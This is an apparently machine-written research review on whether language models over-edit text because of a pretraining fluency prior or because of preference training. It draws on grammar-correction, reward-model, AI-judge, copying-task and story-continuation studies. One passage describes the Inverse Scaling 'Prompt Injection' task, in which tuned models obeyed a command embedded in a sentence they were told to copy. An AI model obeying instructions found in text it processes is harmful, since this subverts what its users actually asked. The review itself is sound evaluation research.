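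Rewarding small edits reduces over-editing in code. When Ke and colleagues added such a reward, the share of repairs that passed and stayed as small as the reference fix reached 81.6 per cent, and Zhu and colleagues reduced excess edit distance to 0.050 on bugs outside the training distribution. But a large enough penalty could reduce over-editing whatever its source, as could a preservation instruction. A more informative experiment would cancel only the raters' bonus in the reward. If preference training is the cause, over-editing should then stay at the level of the SFT model. If that level is already high, most of the problem began before preference training.

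## Do people, reward models and AI judges prefer text with needless changes?

Preference training can reward needless changes only if they help an answer win comparisons. The comparisons may be made by people, reward models or AI judges, which are language models prompted to pick the better of two answers. Many experiments have asked such evaluators to judge corrected texts, but the source texts usually contained errors. A heavier edit may then win because it fixed more errors, which doesn't show that evaluators prefer needless changes.

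### Human ratings of corrections

People tend to like fluent corrections. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (Ryu, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compares automatic scores with SEEDA, a collection of human judgements of corrected sentences. One of these scores, ERRANT, rewards edits that match a human reference and penalises any others. Across twelve correction systems, ERRANT scores rose with the human ratings (a correlation of 0.39). When two sets of fluent corrections by people were added, the correlation became −0.58, because raters placed those two sets high and ERRANT scored them low.

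Raters sometimes have good reason to prefer text with more changes. *Analyzing the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in Grammatical Error Correction* (2023) describes 24 sentences in the JFLEG test set and 14 in another collection for which raters scored both models' corrections well above the human reference. Usually the human editor had left in an error or awkward phrase that the models revised, so at least some of these changes were needed.

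Models often make useful and needless changes together. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT or Grammarly?*, had two annotators review 20 corrected sentences. ChatGPT missed 3 errors, while Grammarly, a commercial checker, missed 14 and GECToR, a research system, missed 13. But ChatGPT also made 30 changes that went beyond the reference correction, compared with 1 for Grammarly and none for GECToR. In one sentence it replaced "chances" with "opportunities". *Is ChatGPT a Highly Fluent Grammatical Error Correction System?* (2023) also reports that ChatGPT missed fewer errors than other systems in both short and long sentences.

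A rater comparing ChatGPT's version with GECToR's therefore has good reason to choose ChatGPT's, even if they don't care about the swapped synonym. Preference training would then reward the synonym along with the corrections.

Raters notice the extra changes when the rating scale covers them. In *Evaluation of really good grammatical error correction* (2023), raters scored corrections of Swedish learners' sentences, and GPT-3 came close to human correctors on grammaticality and fluency. The raters also recorded how far each correction differed from the original. They nearly always found minor differences or none in the human corrections, but many moderate and substantial differences in the output of every automatic system, including GPT-3.

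### Familiar wording and fashionable wording

Typicality bias would directly reward some needless changes. With α = 0.57, the lower of Zhang and colleagues' two estimates, raising a text's average log-probability per token by one unit adds 0.57 to its reward.

The longer the text, the less a single edit changes that average. Replacing "damp" with "wildfire" in a ten-token sentence raises it by 0.64, so the reward gap is 0.36 and raters should choose "wildfire" 59 per cent of the time. In a 100-token paragraph, they should choose it only 51 per cent of the time, and a model would have to make ten such replacements to get back to 59 per cent. If the estimate carries over to editing, typicality bias adds little reward for swapping one synonym but a noticeable amount for making a whole paragraph more typical.

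Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied words that tuned models use far more often than base models do. They had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2-3B continue almost 10,000 biomedical abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the tuned model's. The base model rarely uses such words, so if raters preferred them, that would suggest raters like polish rather than typical text.

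To test for that preference, Juzek and Ward had the tuned model write hundreds of versions of the same abstract from a list of keywords. They paired the versions that scored highest and lowest for overused words, matching them for length. They left out versions with the most notorious chatbot words, such as "realm", because of a backlash against those words. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. After they excluded people who rushed or failed attention checks, 4,039 ratings of 30 pairs remained. Raters chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4 per cent of the time.

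The evidence for even this slight preference is weaker than the main test suggests. That test gives a clearly significant result, but it treats every rating as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. The significance they report for that model is for a difference from zero, but the relevant comparison is with an even split of 50 per cent. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the model's estimate is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in eight.

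Raters chose the version with more overused words only 46.6 per cent of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5 per cent in the other pairs. This fits poorly with the theory that raters' tastes caused the increase in overused words, because "nuanced" had increased more than any other word between the base and tuned models. Juzek and Ward, who had not planned this comparison, suggest that the word may have stood out and put raters off, as "delve" seems to have done in earlier work. In their own earlier experiment, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), they recruited 201 people in India to compare abstracts with and without overused words.

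### When raters choose the smaller edit

Developers usually found smaller repairs easier to review. The three developers who judged faithfulness for Zhu and colleagues also said which repair in each of the 100 pairs was easier to review and understand. Both repairs in a pair passed the tests, and the developers did not know which model had written which. When a majority found one repair easier to review, it had the lower excess edit distance 94.8 per cent of the time, nearly as often as when they judged faithfulness.

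This is good evidence that people can recognize restraint and see a benefit in it. But "more faithful to the original" means almost the same as "less changed", and a longer list of changes usually takes longer to review. Zhu and colleagues did not ask which repair the developers preferred. For one bug with a one-line fix, GPT-5.4 inserted 60 lines, including code to check inputs, convert data types and handle missing values. A developer who wanted the most robust function might choose that version even if they found it harder to review.

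An older comparison of writing tools provides only limited evidence about restraint. Raheja, Kumar and colleagues (2023) trained *CoEDIT*, a model with 3 billion parameters, on specific editing tasks and compared it with GPT-3's editing model, which had 175 billion. Linguists chose the better edit for each of 50 inputs, considering fluency, accuracy and preservation of meaning. They preferred CoEDIT's edit for 64 per cent of the inputs and GPT-3's for 10 per cent, called 4 per cent a tie and rejected both edits for 22 per cent.

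Asking evaluators about meaning should have counted against careless rewriting. However, they did not compare the size of the edits, and CoEDIT was trained on paraphrasing and simplification as well as grammar, so it may have won by following each instruction better, without necessarily changing less. The gap also nearly disappeared when instructions combined several tasks, such as simplifying and paraphrasing, with 38 per cent of comparisons won by a version of CoEDIT trained on such combinations and 34 per cent by GPT-3.

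Which edit wins therefore depends largely on the question raters are asked. The polished version has an advantage if they are choosing the text that reads better, but the near-copy does if they are choosing the one more faithful to the original. If they are asked for the better answer overall, each rater must decide how much restraint matters.

### What reward models score highly

Ryu and colleagues also trained a reward model for grammar correction, called SURE, which scores a correction using only the source sentence and the corrected one. They gathered human corrections and the output of existing systems, and had GPT-4o write two more versions of each sentence, one with minimal edits and one freely rewritten. Three language models then compared pairs of corrections, and Ryu and colleagues kept the 2,400 pairs on which all three chose the same winner.

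The three models also scored grammaticality, faithfulness to the source's meaning, and fluency, which required a sentence to sound natural as well as be grammatical. None of these criteria penalizes larger edits. Replacing a correct word with a more idiomatic synonym doesn't lower the score if the meaning survives, and it may raise the score for fluency. Every source sentence also had at least two errors, so an exact copy was never the right answer in the training pairs. Training a correction model to maximize such a score would do little to discourage it from changing good text.

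SURE reflects human choices fairly well. When SEEDA compared a system that rewrites with a more traditional one, SURE gave the same winner as raters who judged the edits 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 39.8 per cent for ERRANT. In a separate test, Ryu and colleagues trained SURE with and without the rewritten versions. Including them lowered agreement from 80.8 to 79.1 per cent with raters who judged edits, but left it at 82 per cent with raters who judged whole sentences. The difference is small, but it fits the idea that people tolerate rewriting less when they look at individual changes.

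*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing needless wording, because it compares versions of the same answer. It studies a Mandarin construction that means "not X, but Y". The construction is useful for correcting a misconception, but chatbots often use it when nobody has suggested X. It was 2.5 to 9.2 times as frequent in answers from five commercial models as in a sample of human writing. Of 307 uses examined, 53 per cent were correct but unneeded.

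They rewrote these sentences as "Y, not X", which keeps the content, and as "Y" alone, which drops the contrast. Five reward models then scored the answers. Where the contrast was unnecessary, three of them scored the original above the reordered version in 68 to 77 per cent of comparisons, excluding ties. A fourth slightly favoured the original, and the fifth favoured the reordered version. The first three still favoured the original among pairs that another model had given identical quality scores. Reordering hardly changes the length, so a preference for longer answers is unlikely to explain this result.

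These percentages count how often the original scored higher, not by how much. A tiny difference counts as a win, but it would have little effect in training, where the size of the gap matters. The original was always the model's own sentence and the alternative was an edited version of it, so a reward model that simply penalized slightly unnatural edits would produce the same pattern.

Peng and colleagues also had two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol, compare the original with plain "Y". On a scale where 0.5 is a tie and 1 is a clear win for the original, Claude's average was 0.63 and GPT's was 0.52 when nothing in the context called for the contrast. Neither judge favoured the original more strongly when the contrast was needed. In one answer about Lionel Messi's World Cup title, the judge called the sentence "slightly odd logically" but still preferred it because it read smoothly.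 The judges may have favoured the original partly because it is longer than plain "Y".

The same preference appears in data that developers use for training. In the public preference data for the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 model families, the winning answers were 14.7 and 26.5 per cent more likely, respectively, to contain the construction than the losing ones. This is a correlation, so the winning answers may have won for other reasons.

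### AI judges before and after training

If preference training teaches a model that predictable text is better, the model should favour such text more strongly as a judge after that training. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this on OLMo-2 and Zephyr, two open families of models with 7 billion parameters. They gave each judge 200 pairs of short stories by the other family and measured the probability that it would name story A or story B as better. This method works even for base models, which cannot reliably follow instructions.

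They averaged the results over both display orders and estimated how much the choice depended on predictability when length was equal. They also checked whether each judge preferred a story to the same words in random order, and every judge did when the question was which story was better. The table converts their estimates into percentage points for a pair with an average difference in predictability.

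| Stage of the judge | OLMo-2 | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.3 points towards the more predictable story | 0.8 points away from it |
| SFT | 1.9 points towards | 0.8 points away |
| DPO | 2.6 points towards | 2.5 points away |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable results | 2.8 points towards | No such stage |

The preference for predictable stories barely changed in OLMo-2 and weakened slightly in Zephyr. These estimates are imprecise because the stories came from only ten writing prompts. Even so, the upper bound on any growth is 2.7 points for an average pair of stories and about 5 points for the pairs that differ most.

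This is evidence against the idea that preference training makes models strongly favour typical text, at least at this size. It is weaker evidence about over-editing, because the judges compared whole stories and had no source text to preserve. A model's choices as a judge may also differ from the reward that shaped its writing, so a biased reward could change how a model writes without changing which story it picks.

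OLMo-2's base model already leaned towards predictable stories, and its estimate was the only one in the table clearly different from zero. It had no preference training, so this lean can't have come from raters. Nik Khah and Bahreini also cite earlier work in which AI judges scored predictable text higher than people did. If developers use such judges to label preference data, the fluency prior could enter the reward through them. Preference training would then strengthen the pull towards typical text, even though the bias came from pretraining rather than human taste.

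Training changed some other habits more. When asked which story was more creative, both model families became more inclined to choose the longer one, and their answers depended more on display order. The average difference between the two orders grew from 15 to 37 percentage points in OLMo-2 and from 15 to 21 in Zephyr. But the trained judges no longer handled this question properly. Zephyr's SFT model called the scrambled text more creative 87 per cent of the time. When asked which story was better, Zephyr again became more inclined to choose the longer one, while OLMo-2 leaned further towards shorter stories.

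Nik Khah and Bahreini then tried to create pairs of stories that differed in predictability but were equally good. Sampling at a higher temperature made stories less predictable, but one story contradicted itself about whether a river existed. They also paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. They read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. But three of the eight less predictable stories had serious breaks in logic, so the researchers' preference may have had little to do with familiarity.

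### Comparing a correct text with a polished copy

Editing avoids much of this difficulty, because a sentence can be unusual and still be correct. The most direct test of the preference explanation compares a minimal correction with the same correction plus unnecessary changes. If the passage has no errors, the minimal correction is an exact copy. None of the experiments described here compares such a copy with a needlessly polished version. Researchers could also measure how much the question matters by asking one group of raters which answer is better and another group which answer did what the writer asked.

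An experiment with human raters would need about 3,400 independent comparisons to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a preference as small as 52.4 per cent. A bias of that size could still matter, because it corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1. If the starting model rewrites heavily 20 per cent of the time, ideal preference training with that gap would raise the share to 27 per cent with β = 0.25 and to 40 per cent with β = 0.1. Testing reward models would be much cheaper, since a program could score thousands of pairs and record each reward gap.

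## Do base models correct text that they were asked only to copy?

When a base model changes a sentence it was asked only to repeat, preference training cannot be the cause, because the model has had none. The pull towards typical text is a likely cause.

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest for tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. Of the 99 entries, 11 won prizes. One winner, Resisting Correction, tests whether a model will repeat a sentence that contains something odd.

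### How the test works

Each prompt begins "Repeat the input" and shows two ordinary sentences, each followed by an exact copy. One of them is "Elizabeth did not know what to make of it." The third sentence contains a mistake, such as "We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions." The prompt also supplies the start of its copy, up to "follow", so the model only has to produce the next word. The model passes if it gives "prios" a higher probability than "priors". Guessing would be 50 per cent accurate.

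The set has 7,344 items. Some contain a misspelling or a plural in place of a singular, and others change one word of a famous quotation. Crowd workers checked a random sample of at least 50 items and agreed with the expected answer every time, so people find the request clear.

Many of the corrections would be welcome in another setting, since the writer of "prios" surely meant "priors". They count as over-editing here only because the models were asked to copy the text. The altered quotations are closer to the usual problem, because they can be grammatical and merely unexpected. But the published accuracy combines all the items, so it doesn't show how often models change correct wording.

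Choosing between two words is also an easy test. A model passes even if it only slightly prefers the original word, although it would then often make the change when sampling. The prompt also includes a faithful copy of the start of the sentence, so the model has had no chance to drift from the source. A failure is therefore strong evidence of a pull towards typical text, but a pass is little guide to how well the model would copy a whole page. McKenzie and colleagues also show GPT-4 correcting the spelling in an answer that it wrote itself, so the failures are not just a product of the scoring.

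### Larger base models failed more often

In several model families, including GPT-3 and Anthropic's early research models, small base models usually repeated the unusual word, and larger ones did so less often. Accuracy showed signs of recovering at the largest sizes in OPT, Gopher and Chinchilla, but Chinchilla was the only one of the three whose largest model did better than its smallest.

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the same test on PaLM, a family of base models from Google. They also tried adding one more demonstration to the prompt.

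| Parameters in PaLM | Accuracy with the original prompt | Accuracy with one added demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 92.6% | 95.2% |
| 8 billion | 72.8% | 90.9% |
| 62 billion | 76.7% | 96.6% |
| 540 billion | 82.7% | 98.4% |

With the original prompt, the model with 8 billion parameters failed on 27 per cent of the items and the smallest model on 7 per cent. The smallest model was also trained on only 40 billion tokens of text, while the others were trained on 780 billion. The fluency prior should grow with both size and training data, so the larger model's higher failure rate fits that explanation whichever difference caused it.

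Wei and colleagues suggest that each prize-winning task contains an easier one, which in this case is to write the most likely continuation. They propose that small models can do neither task and score near chance, medium-sized models do the easier one, and large models learn to ignore it. They call this speculative, and the claim about small models does not fit Resisting Correction, where the smallest model was right 93 per cent of the time and so could already copy. More probably, models learn to copy early and go on learning which words are typical, until that knowledge is strong enough to interfere with copying.

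### One more demonstration removed most of the failures

The added demonstration was another item from the same set with its answer, so it presumably showed a faulty sentence copied without correction. It cut failures in the largest PaLM model from 17.3 to 1.6 per cent. If a passage had ten words that the model was as likely to change as those in the test, each independently of the others, the chance of at least one change would fall from about 85 to 15 per cent.

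The original demonstrations could be mistaken for examples of correction, because both sentences are free of errors and a corrected version would be identical to an exact copy. Only the instruction to repeat shows that the task is copying.

Suppose a model assigns odds of 4 to 1 that its task is to copy text rather than correct it (the numbers here are invented). It is then given a third example, in which a misspelling is left unchanged. Someone copying would always leave the misspelling in, while someone correcting might miss it one time in 20. The odds that the task is to copy therefore rise to 80 to 1, and the probability that it is to correct falls from 20 per cent to about 1 per cent.

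The demonstration did not change what PaLM had learned about English during pretraining, so most of its failures were avoidable. The fluency prior made "priors" a likely output, but whether PaLM wrote it depended largely on how it interpreted the task. This is evidence that the request determines how much weight the model gives the source, and against a prior so strong that it overrides any request.

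McKenzie and colleagues gave Gopher, Chinchilla and Anthropic's base models up to 72 demonstrations, or as many as fit in the context window. Accuracy on Resisting Correction rose at first but fell at the two largest numbers of demonstrations. They call this result unexpected and do not explain it.

### The failure appears late in pretraining, if at all

In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) tested eight Pythia base models, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in pretraining between 4 billion and 300 billion tokens. If the fluency prior simply grew stronger with size and training, accuracy on Resisting Correction should have fallen as either increased.

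Larger Pythia models generally copied better, as did models that had trained on more text. The exception was the largest model, which was among the best at the task but got worse late in training. Michaelov and Bergen point out that a single model can have quirks, and that confirming the decline would require testing larger models.

Results from Anthropic's models give some support for it. McKenzie and colleagues tested the models at 15 points during pretraining. For most sizes, accuracy dipped early and then jumped at around a billion tokens, which may be when the models learned to copy reliably. Accuracy dropped again towards the end only in the largest model, which has 52 billion parameters.

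Training therefore seems to strengthen both the ability to copy and the expectation of typical wording, which work against each other. The gain in copying matters more in small models, but in some large ones the expectation eventually outweighs it. The size at which this happens differs between model families. PaLM had already got worse at 8 billion parameters, while Pythia was still improving at that size. This may be partly because PaLM had been trained on more than twice as much text.

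All this supports a limited version of the fluency-prior explanation. Base models do sometimes correct text they should copy, so this kind of over-editing does not require preference training. But they copy most of the test items correctly, and a clearer prompt fixes most of the rest.

### Did tuning make copying worse?

Accuracy fell more steeply with size in two series of tuned models, Anthropic's RLHF models and OpenAI's FeedME versions of GPT-3. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that training a model to follow instructions can make the problem worse. They found this surprising because "repeat the input" is an instruction.

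This is one of the few results comparing base and tuned models on a copying task, but it doesn't isolate preference training. OpenAI made the FeedME models by fine-tuning GPT-3 on answers that a language model had written and human evaluators had rated highly. This is SFT, with no reward model or reinforcement learning. But human taste still influenced the training, because the evaluators' ratings determined which answers the model imitated. If evaluators liked tidy text, the FeedME models could have learned to tidy from the examples alone.

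Anthropic's RLHF models had preference training, but they were designed to take input as dialogue. McKenzie and colleagues gave them the same plain text they gave the base models, and acknowledge that this may have affected the results. A model that normally answers a user could respond differently to plain text than to a request in a conversation.

Another series of Anthropic models was also meant for prompts in dialogue format, but had no training on human judgements. Anthropic had trained them to write what the base model writes when it is prompted to act as a helpful, harmless and honest chatbot. If the missing dialogue format caused the steeper decline, these models should have shown that decline too. McKenzie and colleagues mention it only for RLHF and FeedME, which suggests that the format was not the whole cause. The evidence is weak because they do not discuss the comparison.

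A steeper decline also doesn't necessarily mean a lower score, because a tuned series could start above the base models at small sizes and end below them at large ones. Tuning would then help small models and harm large ones. McKenzie and colleagues also didn't give any of the tuned series extra demonstrations. One more example might have fixed the problem, as it did for PaLM, which would suggest that the fault was in how the tuned models interpreted the prompt.

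Tuning can also disrupt copying for reasons unrelated to polish. In Prompt Injection, another task from the contest, a model has to repeat or capitalize a sentence that is itself a command, such as one to list the Seven Dwarves. The prompt includes a warning not to obey the command. Large models in the FeedME and RLHF series did worst, probably because they had learned to follow instructions and followed this one too. Some failures on Resisting Correction could have a similar cause. A model that has learned to be helpful may treat a misspelling as a problem to solve, even if no rater ever preferred a needless edit.

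In a third task, Memo Trap, the model has no sentence to copy and must end a well-known quotation with a different word, such as "heavy" instead of "fonder" after "Absence makes the heart grow". The largest PaLM model did this on only 40 per cent of the items, compared with 83 per cent on Resisting Correction. The tasks differ in other ways, but having a source in the prompt probably makes a model much less likely to revert to familiar text. GPT-4 and an early version of it with RLHF both scored below chance on Memo Trap, so RLHF did not remove the pull towards familiar text.

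### Longer reasoning improved copying

The models in the contest are now several generations old. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) repeated nine of the contest's tasks with Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, which are reasoning models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers varied how long each model reasoned by stating a token budget in Claude's prompt and by choosing a low, medium or high setting for the OpenAI models.

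All three became more accurate on Resisting Correction as they reasoned for longer. Their developers had trained them heavily after pretraining, so a model can still copy a fault after such training. The extra steps probably helped the models recognize that they had to copy the text exactly. Reasoning didn't always help with familiar phrases, though. On Memo Trap, o3 and o4-mini improved, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it.

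Wei and colleagues had already tried written reasoning with PaLM. The largest model got 98.3 per cent of the items right with one fixed demonstration, and 98.1 per cent when that demonstration included an explanation. Reasoning made little difference once an example had made the task clear. The smallest model fell from 96.1 to 0.8 per cent when the explanation was added, but probably because it had trouble writing out a chain of reasoning, not because it had become more likely to correct the text.

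Transcribing handwriting would be a harder test of copying. A model can copy typed text by repeating tokens already in the prompt, but it has to recognize handwritten words from an image, and guessing the more common word is sensible when a letter is unclear. A misreading can therefore look exactly like a silent correction, as when "recieve" comes out as "receive". To tell them apart, an experimenter could put correctly spelled and misspelled words in the same handwriting. If the model transcribed the correctly spelled words accurately but kept changing the misspelled ones to the standard spelling, general difficulty reading the handwriting would not explain the changes.

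### Base and chat models on grammar correction

Copying tests can't establish how models behave when some changes are wanted. The obvious next step is to give a base model and its chat version the same sentences written by learners and count the needless edits each makes.

The grammar studies described so far do not compare base models with tuned ones. Davis and colleagues chose open models with instruction tuning because most of their prompts contained instructions. *Is ChatGPT a Highly Fluent Grammatical Error Correction System?* does not compare ChatGPT with a base version. The closest substitute is to compare tuned models that had different kinds of further training.

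Davis and colleagues tested models on essays by intermediate learners. Three of the models did best with the same prompt, which had no examples and asked for the smallest possible change. For every 100 edits the annotators made, a model with recall R and precision P makes 100 × R edits that match theirs and 100 × R × (1/P − 1) that don't.

| Model | Matching edits per 100 by annotators | Other edits per 100 by annotators |
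|---|---|---|
| OPT-IML (30 billion parameters) | 18 | 14 |
| Stable Beluga 2 | 43 | 66 |
| Llama 2 chat (70 billion parameters) | 43 | 98 |

The last two rows are the most informative. Stability AI reportedly made Stable Beluga 2 by applying only SFT to the Llama 2 base model, while Meta applied both SFT and RLHF to the same base model to make its chat version. The two models made the same number of matching edits, but the chat version made about 50% more edits that matched nothing. This is what we would expect if preference training adds to over-editing.

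The gap could have other causes. The two companies used different examples for SFT. Davis and colleagues also found the chat model's output particularly noisy and needed extra rules to strip out stray text. Any stray text the rules missed would count as unwanted edits.

OPT-IML, which was trained on a large collection of tasks by SFT, shows that instruction tuning doesn't always lead to heavy editing. But it edited so little that it missed more than four in five of the annotators' corrections. It also has a different base model and fewer parameters, so its lighter editing may have little to do with its tuning.

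Size had a different effect here than in the copying test. *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (Park, Do and Lee, 2025) lists earlier results for two smaller chat versions of Llama 2 on another collection of essays. The model with 7 billion parameters had a precision of 19.1 per cent and a recall of 34.1 per cent, so for every 100 edits by annotators, it made about 144 that matched none of theirs. The model with 13 billion had 30.6 and 45.0 per cent, or about 102 unmatched edits. The larger model found more errors and made fewer other changes. Some of the smaller model's unmatched edits were probably failed attempts to fix real errors, so the results don't prove that it was more inclined to polish. But they are a reason not to assume that larger models over-edit more just because larger models were worse at copying "prios".

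### Why a fair comparison is difficult

A base model only continues text, so given "Correct the following sentence" and a faulty sentence, it may write a second exercise or a teacher's comment instead of a correction. Demonstrations solve this problem, but they also show the model how much to edit.

As with example answers in SFT, fluent rewrites in the prompt lead to more rewriting, and sentences returned unchanged show that copying is allowed. If a base model edits lightly after such examples, it may have no pull towards typical text, or the examples may have suppressed that pull, as happened with PaLM.

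Examples may influence tuned models less than base models. When *Is ChatGPT a Highly Fluent Grammatical Error Correction System?* gave ChatGPT between zero and five demonstrations drawn from a similar collection of minimal edits, precision stayed between 50.2 and 52.0 per cent. Even if a base model reached, say, 65 per cent with the same five examples, the scores would not show whether tuning had taught ChatGPT to prefer polished text or had only given it a fixed interpretation of "correct" that a few examples could not change.

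Errors in the source also affect what a base model predicts. McKenzie and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on Python code. When the code in the prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote correct code less often than it did after a clean prompt, and the gap grew with model size. They attribute this to the tendency of bugs to occur together in ordinary code. Similarly, a base model given an essay full of mistakes may predict more mistakes and leave them uncorrected. The pull towards typical text could therefore make a base model under-edit a weak writer and over-edit a strong one who uses unusual phrases.

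Plain text also favors the base model over the chat model, as in the copying test. Giving each model the format that suits it avoids this, but the comparison then varies both the prompt and the training.

Researchers could reduce these problems by varying the demonstrations instead of looking for one ideal set. They could give a base model, its SFT version and its preference-trained version the same three sets of examples: one with minimal edits, one with fluent edits, and one with some sentences left unchanged. Running the tuned versions on both plain text and dialogue would show how much the format matters. The test sentences should be correct but unusual, like "The rumour spread like damp". To avoid counting stray text as editing, researchers could compare the probabilities of the original word and its usual replacement, as in Resisting Correction.

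The first version to prefer "wildfire", even after examples that left unusual sentences alone, would point to the stage of training responsible.

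## At which training stage does writing drift towards typical text?

Several of the studies described here follow one model family through its training stages on free writing, such as short stories, where the model has no source text to preserve. They can show when a pull towards typical text appears or grows stronger. None of the studies follows a model family through its training stages on an editing task.

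These studies measure two different things, predictability and variety. A text is predictable if another language model gives its words a high probability. A set of texts is varied if its members differ from one another. Predictable writing is often less varied too, but a model that wrote the same bizarre story every time would score low on both measures.

### Stories became more predictable at SFT

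Nik Khah and Bahreini used the OLMo-2 and Zephyr models as writers as well as judges. Each of the seven versions wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, such as one about the last phone call ever made. They then measured each story's surprise with the base model of the other family, so that a story could not score as predictable just because the model that wrote it and the model that scored it had picked up the same habits in tuning.

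The reader saw the writing prompt before each story. In an earlier scoring without the prompt, short texts looked unpredictable because the first words of a story are hard to guess without knowing the subject. One OLMo-2 story consisting only of the word "Silence" scored 6.2 in that earlier scoring, while the base model's stories averaged 1.9 in the final one.

| Stage that wrote the stories | OLMo-2, change in surprise from base | Zephyr, change in surprise from base |
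|---|---|---|
| SFT | −9.2% | −24.9% |
| DPO | −7.0% | −24.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable results | −7.7% | No such stage |

The whole fall in average surprise came at SFT, and DPO added nothing to it. For Zephyr, average surprise dropped from 2.105 to 1.581, which means that the typical probability (the geometric mean) the reader gave to the next token rose from about 12 to 21 per cent. For OLMo-2, this probability rose from about 15 to 18 per cent.

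Surprise may have fallen at SFT because the model picked unlikely tokens less often, not because it came to prefer different words. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 1, at which a model that spreads its probability widely will often pick an unlikely token. Surprise is very sensitive to such picks. In a separate set of stories, raising the final Zephyr model's temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 increased surprise by 0.77, more than the 0.52 by which it had fallen at SFT. If SFT only made unlikely picks rarer, that change would not affect an editor that uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

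### Why the family's own tuned model found further drift

Nik Khah and Bahreini also scored each story with the base and final versions of a model from the writer's family. They subtracted the surprise under the base version from the surprise under the final version. A negative result means that tuning made stories of this kind more predictable for models in that family.

| Stage that wrote the stories | OLMo-2 | Zephyr |
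|---|---|---|
| Base | +0.434 | +0.243 |
| SFT | −0.121 | −0.139 |
| DPO | −0.567 | −0.325 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable results | −0.581 | No such stage |

By this measure, the drift continued through DPO. The two results are compatible because the second measure is a ratio of probabilities. For a story y of n tokens, written for prompt x, it equals

−(1/n) · log(π_final(y|x) / π_base(y|x))

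Tuning raises this ratio for any kind of answer it encourages, even one that is rare in ordinary text. The final model gave each token in OLMo-2's SFT stories about 1.13 times the probability that the base model did, and each token in the DPO stories about 1.76 times. The outside reader had never learned the habits that DPO encouraged, so it predicted the DPO stories no better than the SFT ones.

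DPO therefore seems to have moved the stories towards a house style rather than further towards ordinary English. This is more consistent with raters rewarding polish than with raters rewarding typical wording. Part of that style is common to chatbots, since many of the same stories were also predictable to the other family's tuned model. After Nik Khah and Bahreini subtracted this shared part, about two-thirds of the change across stages remained for OLMo-2 and a little under half for Zephyr.

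The size of the later drift is uncertain, because models predict their own writing easily. Zephyr's DPO model is also its final model, so it scored its own stories. OLMo-2's DPO stories were scored by a separate final model, but that model was trained directly from the DPO model and writes almost the same way by this measure, so this comparison is also close to a model scoring itself.

### Continuing a human author's story

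A test with a human text in the prompt is closer to editing. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cut off human stories after 40 to 90 per cent of their length and had versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model from four training stages continue them. They used 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops and 100 from a website where anyone can publish. The table gives their results for the *New Yorker* stories. Unevenness is high when a story dwells on one subject and then jumps to another, and low when it moves on in equal steps.

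| Measure | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic changes | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Distance from human style | 0 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Variation in style between stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The difference between base and SFT overstates the effect of training because the prompt also changed. The base model saw only the story's opening, while the tuned versions received it in a chat format with an instruction to continue. The format stayed the same from SFT onwards, so the changes at DPO are easier to attribute to training. The model also wrote five continuations of each opening. Their variation fell to 83 per cent of the base level at SFT and to about 40 per cent after DPO. Preference training thus made the continuations more alike, though not necessarily more predictable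 to an outside reader.

Tuning also muted the stories' emotions. Sentences of conflict made up about 20 per cent of the human continuations, 47 per cent of the base model's and 7.5 per cent of the final model's. Neutral sentences made up 29, 13 and 45 per cent respectively. The final model was closer than the base model to the human level on conflict and equally far from it on neutral sentences, so these figures don't support Li and colleagues' argument that the final model was further from human writing. In three other model families, tuning reduced the combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity from between 55 and 68 per cent to between 33 and 39 per cent, compared with 41 per cent in the human writing.

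The most important finding for editing is that the final model continued a *New Yorker* story in much the same style as an amateur one, even though it had a long passage in the author's voice to follow. The largest distance in style between the three human collections was 0.61, but between the model's continuations of them it was only 0.01.

Base models seem to follow an author's style more closely than models trained further. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) had models continue English texts of many genres from their first 500 words, then compared each continuation with the author's own on six dimensions of style, such as how narrative or informational a text is. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest. Its continuations differed from the author's about as much as the author's first 500 words did. The much older base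 model davinci-002 also did well. Most of the models shifted towards more informational and more explicit prose.

This result fits poorly with a simple version of the fluency-prior explanation, in which pretraining pulls all writing towards an average. Ordinary text comes in many styles, and the most probable continuation of 500 words in one style is usually in the same style. If tuning makes the model less responsive to this context, the model could use typical wording more often, even though it learned that wording in pretraining.

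Again, though, the prompts differed. The tuned models needed an instruction to continue in the same manner for at least five thousand words, and the base models did not. Instructions alone can have a large effect. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long system prompt that ChatGPT used, it wrote in a very different style than it had under the short instruction. They also tested Czech, but neither davinci-002 nor Llama 3.1 produced usable text, so it is unclear whether base models' advantage extends beyond English.

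### Did the base model already converge?

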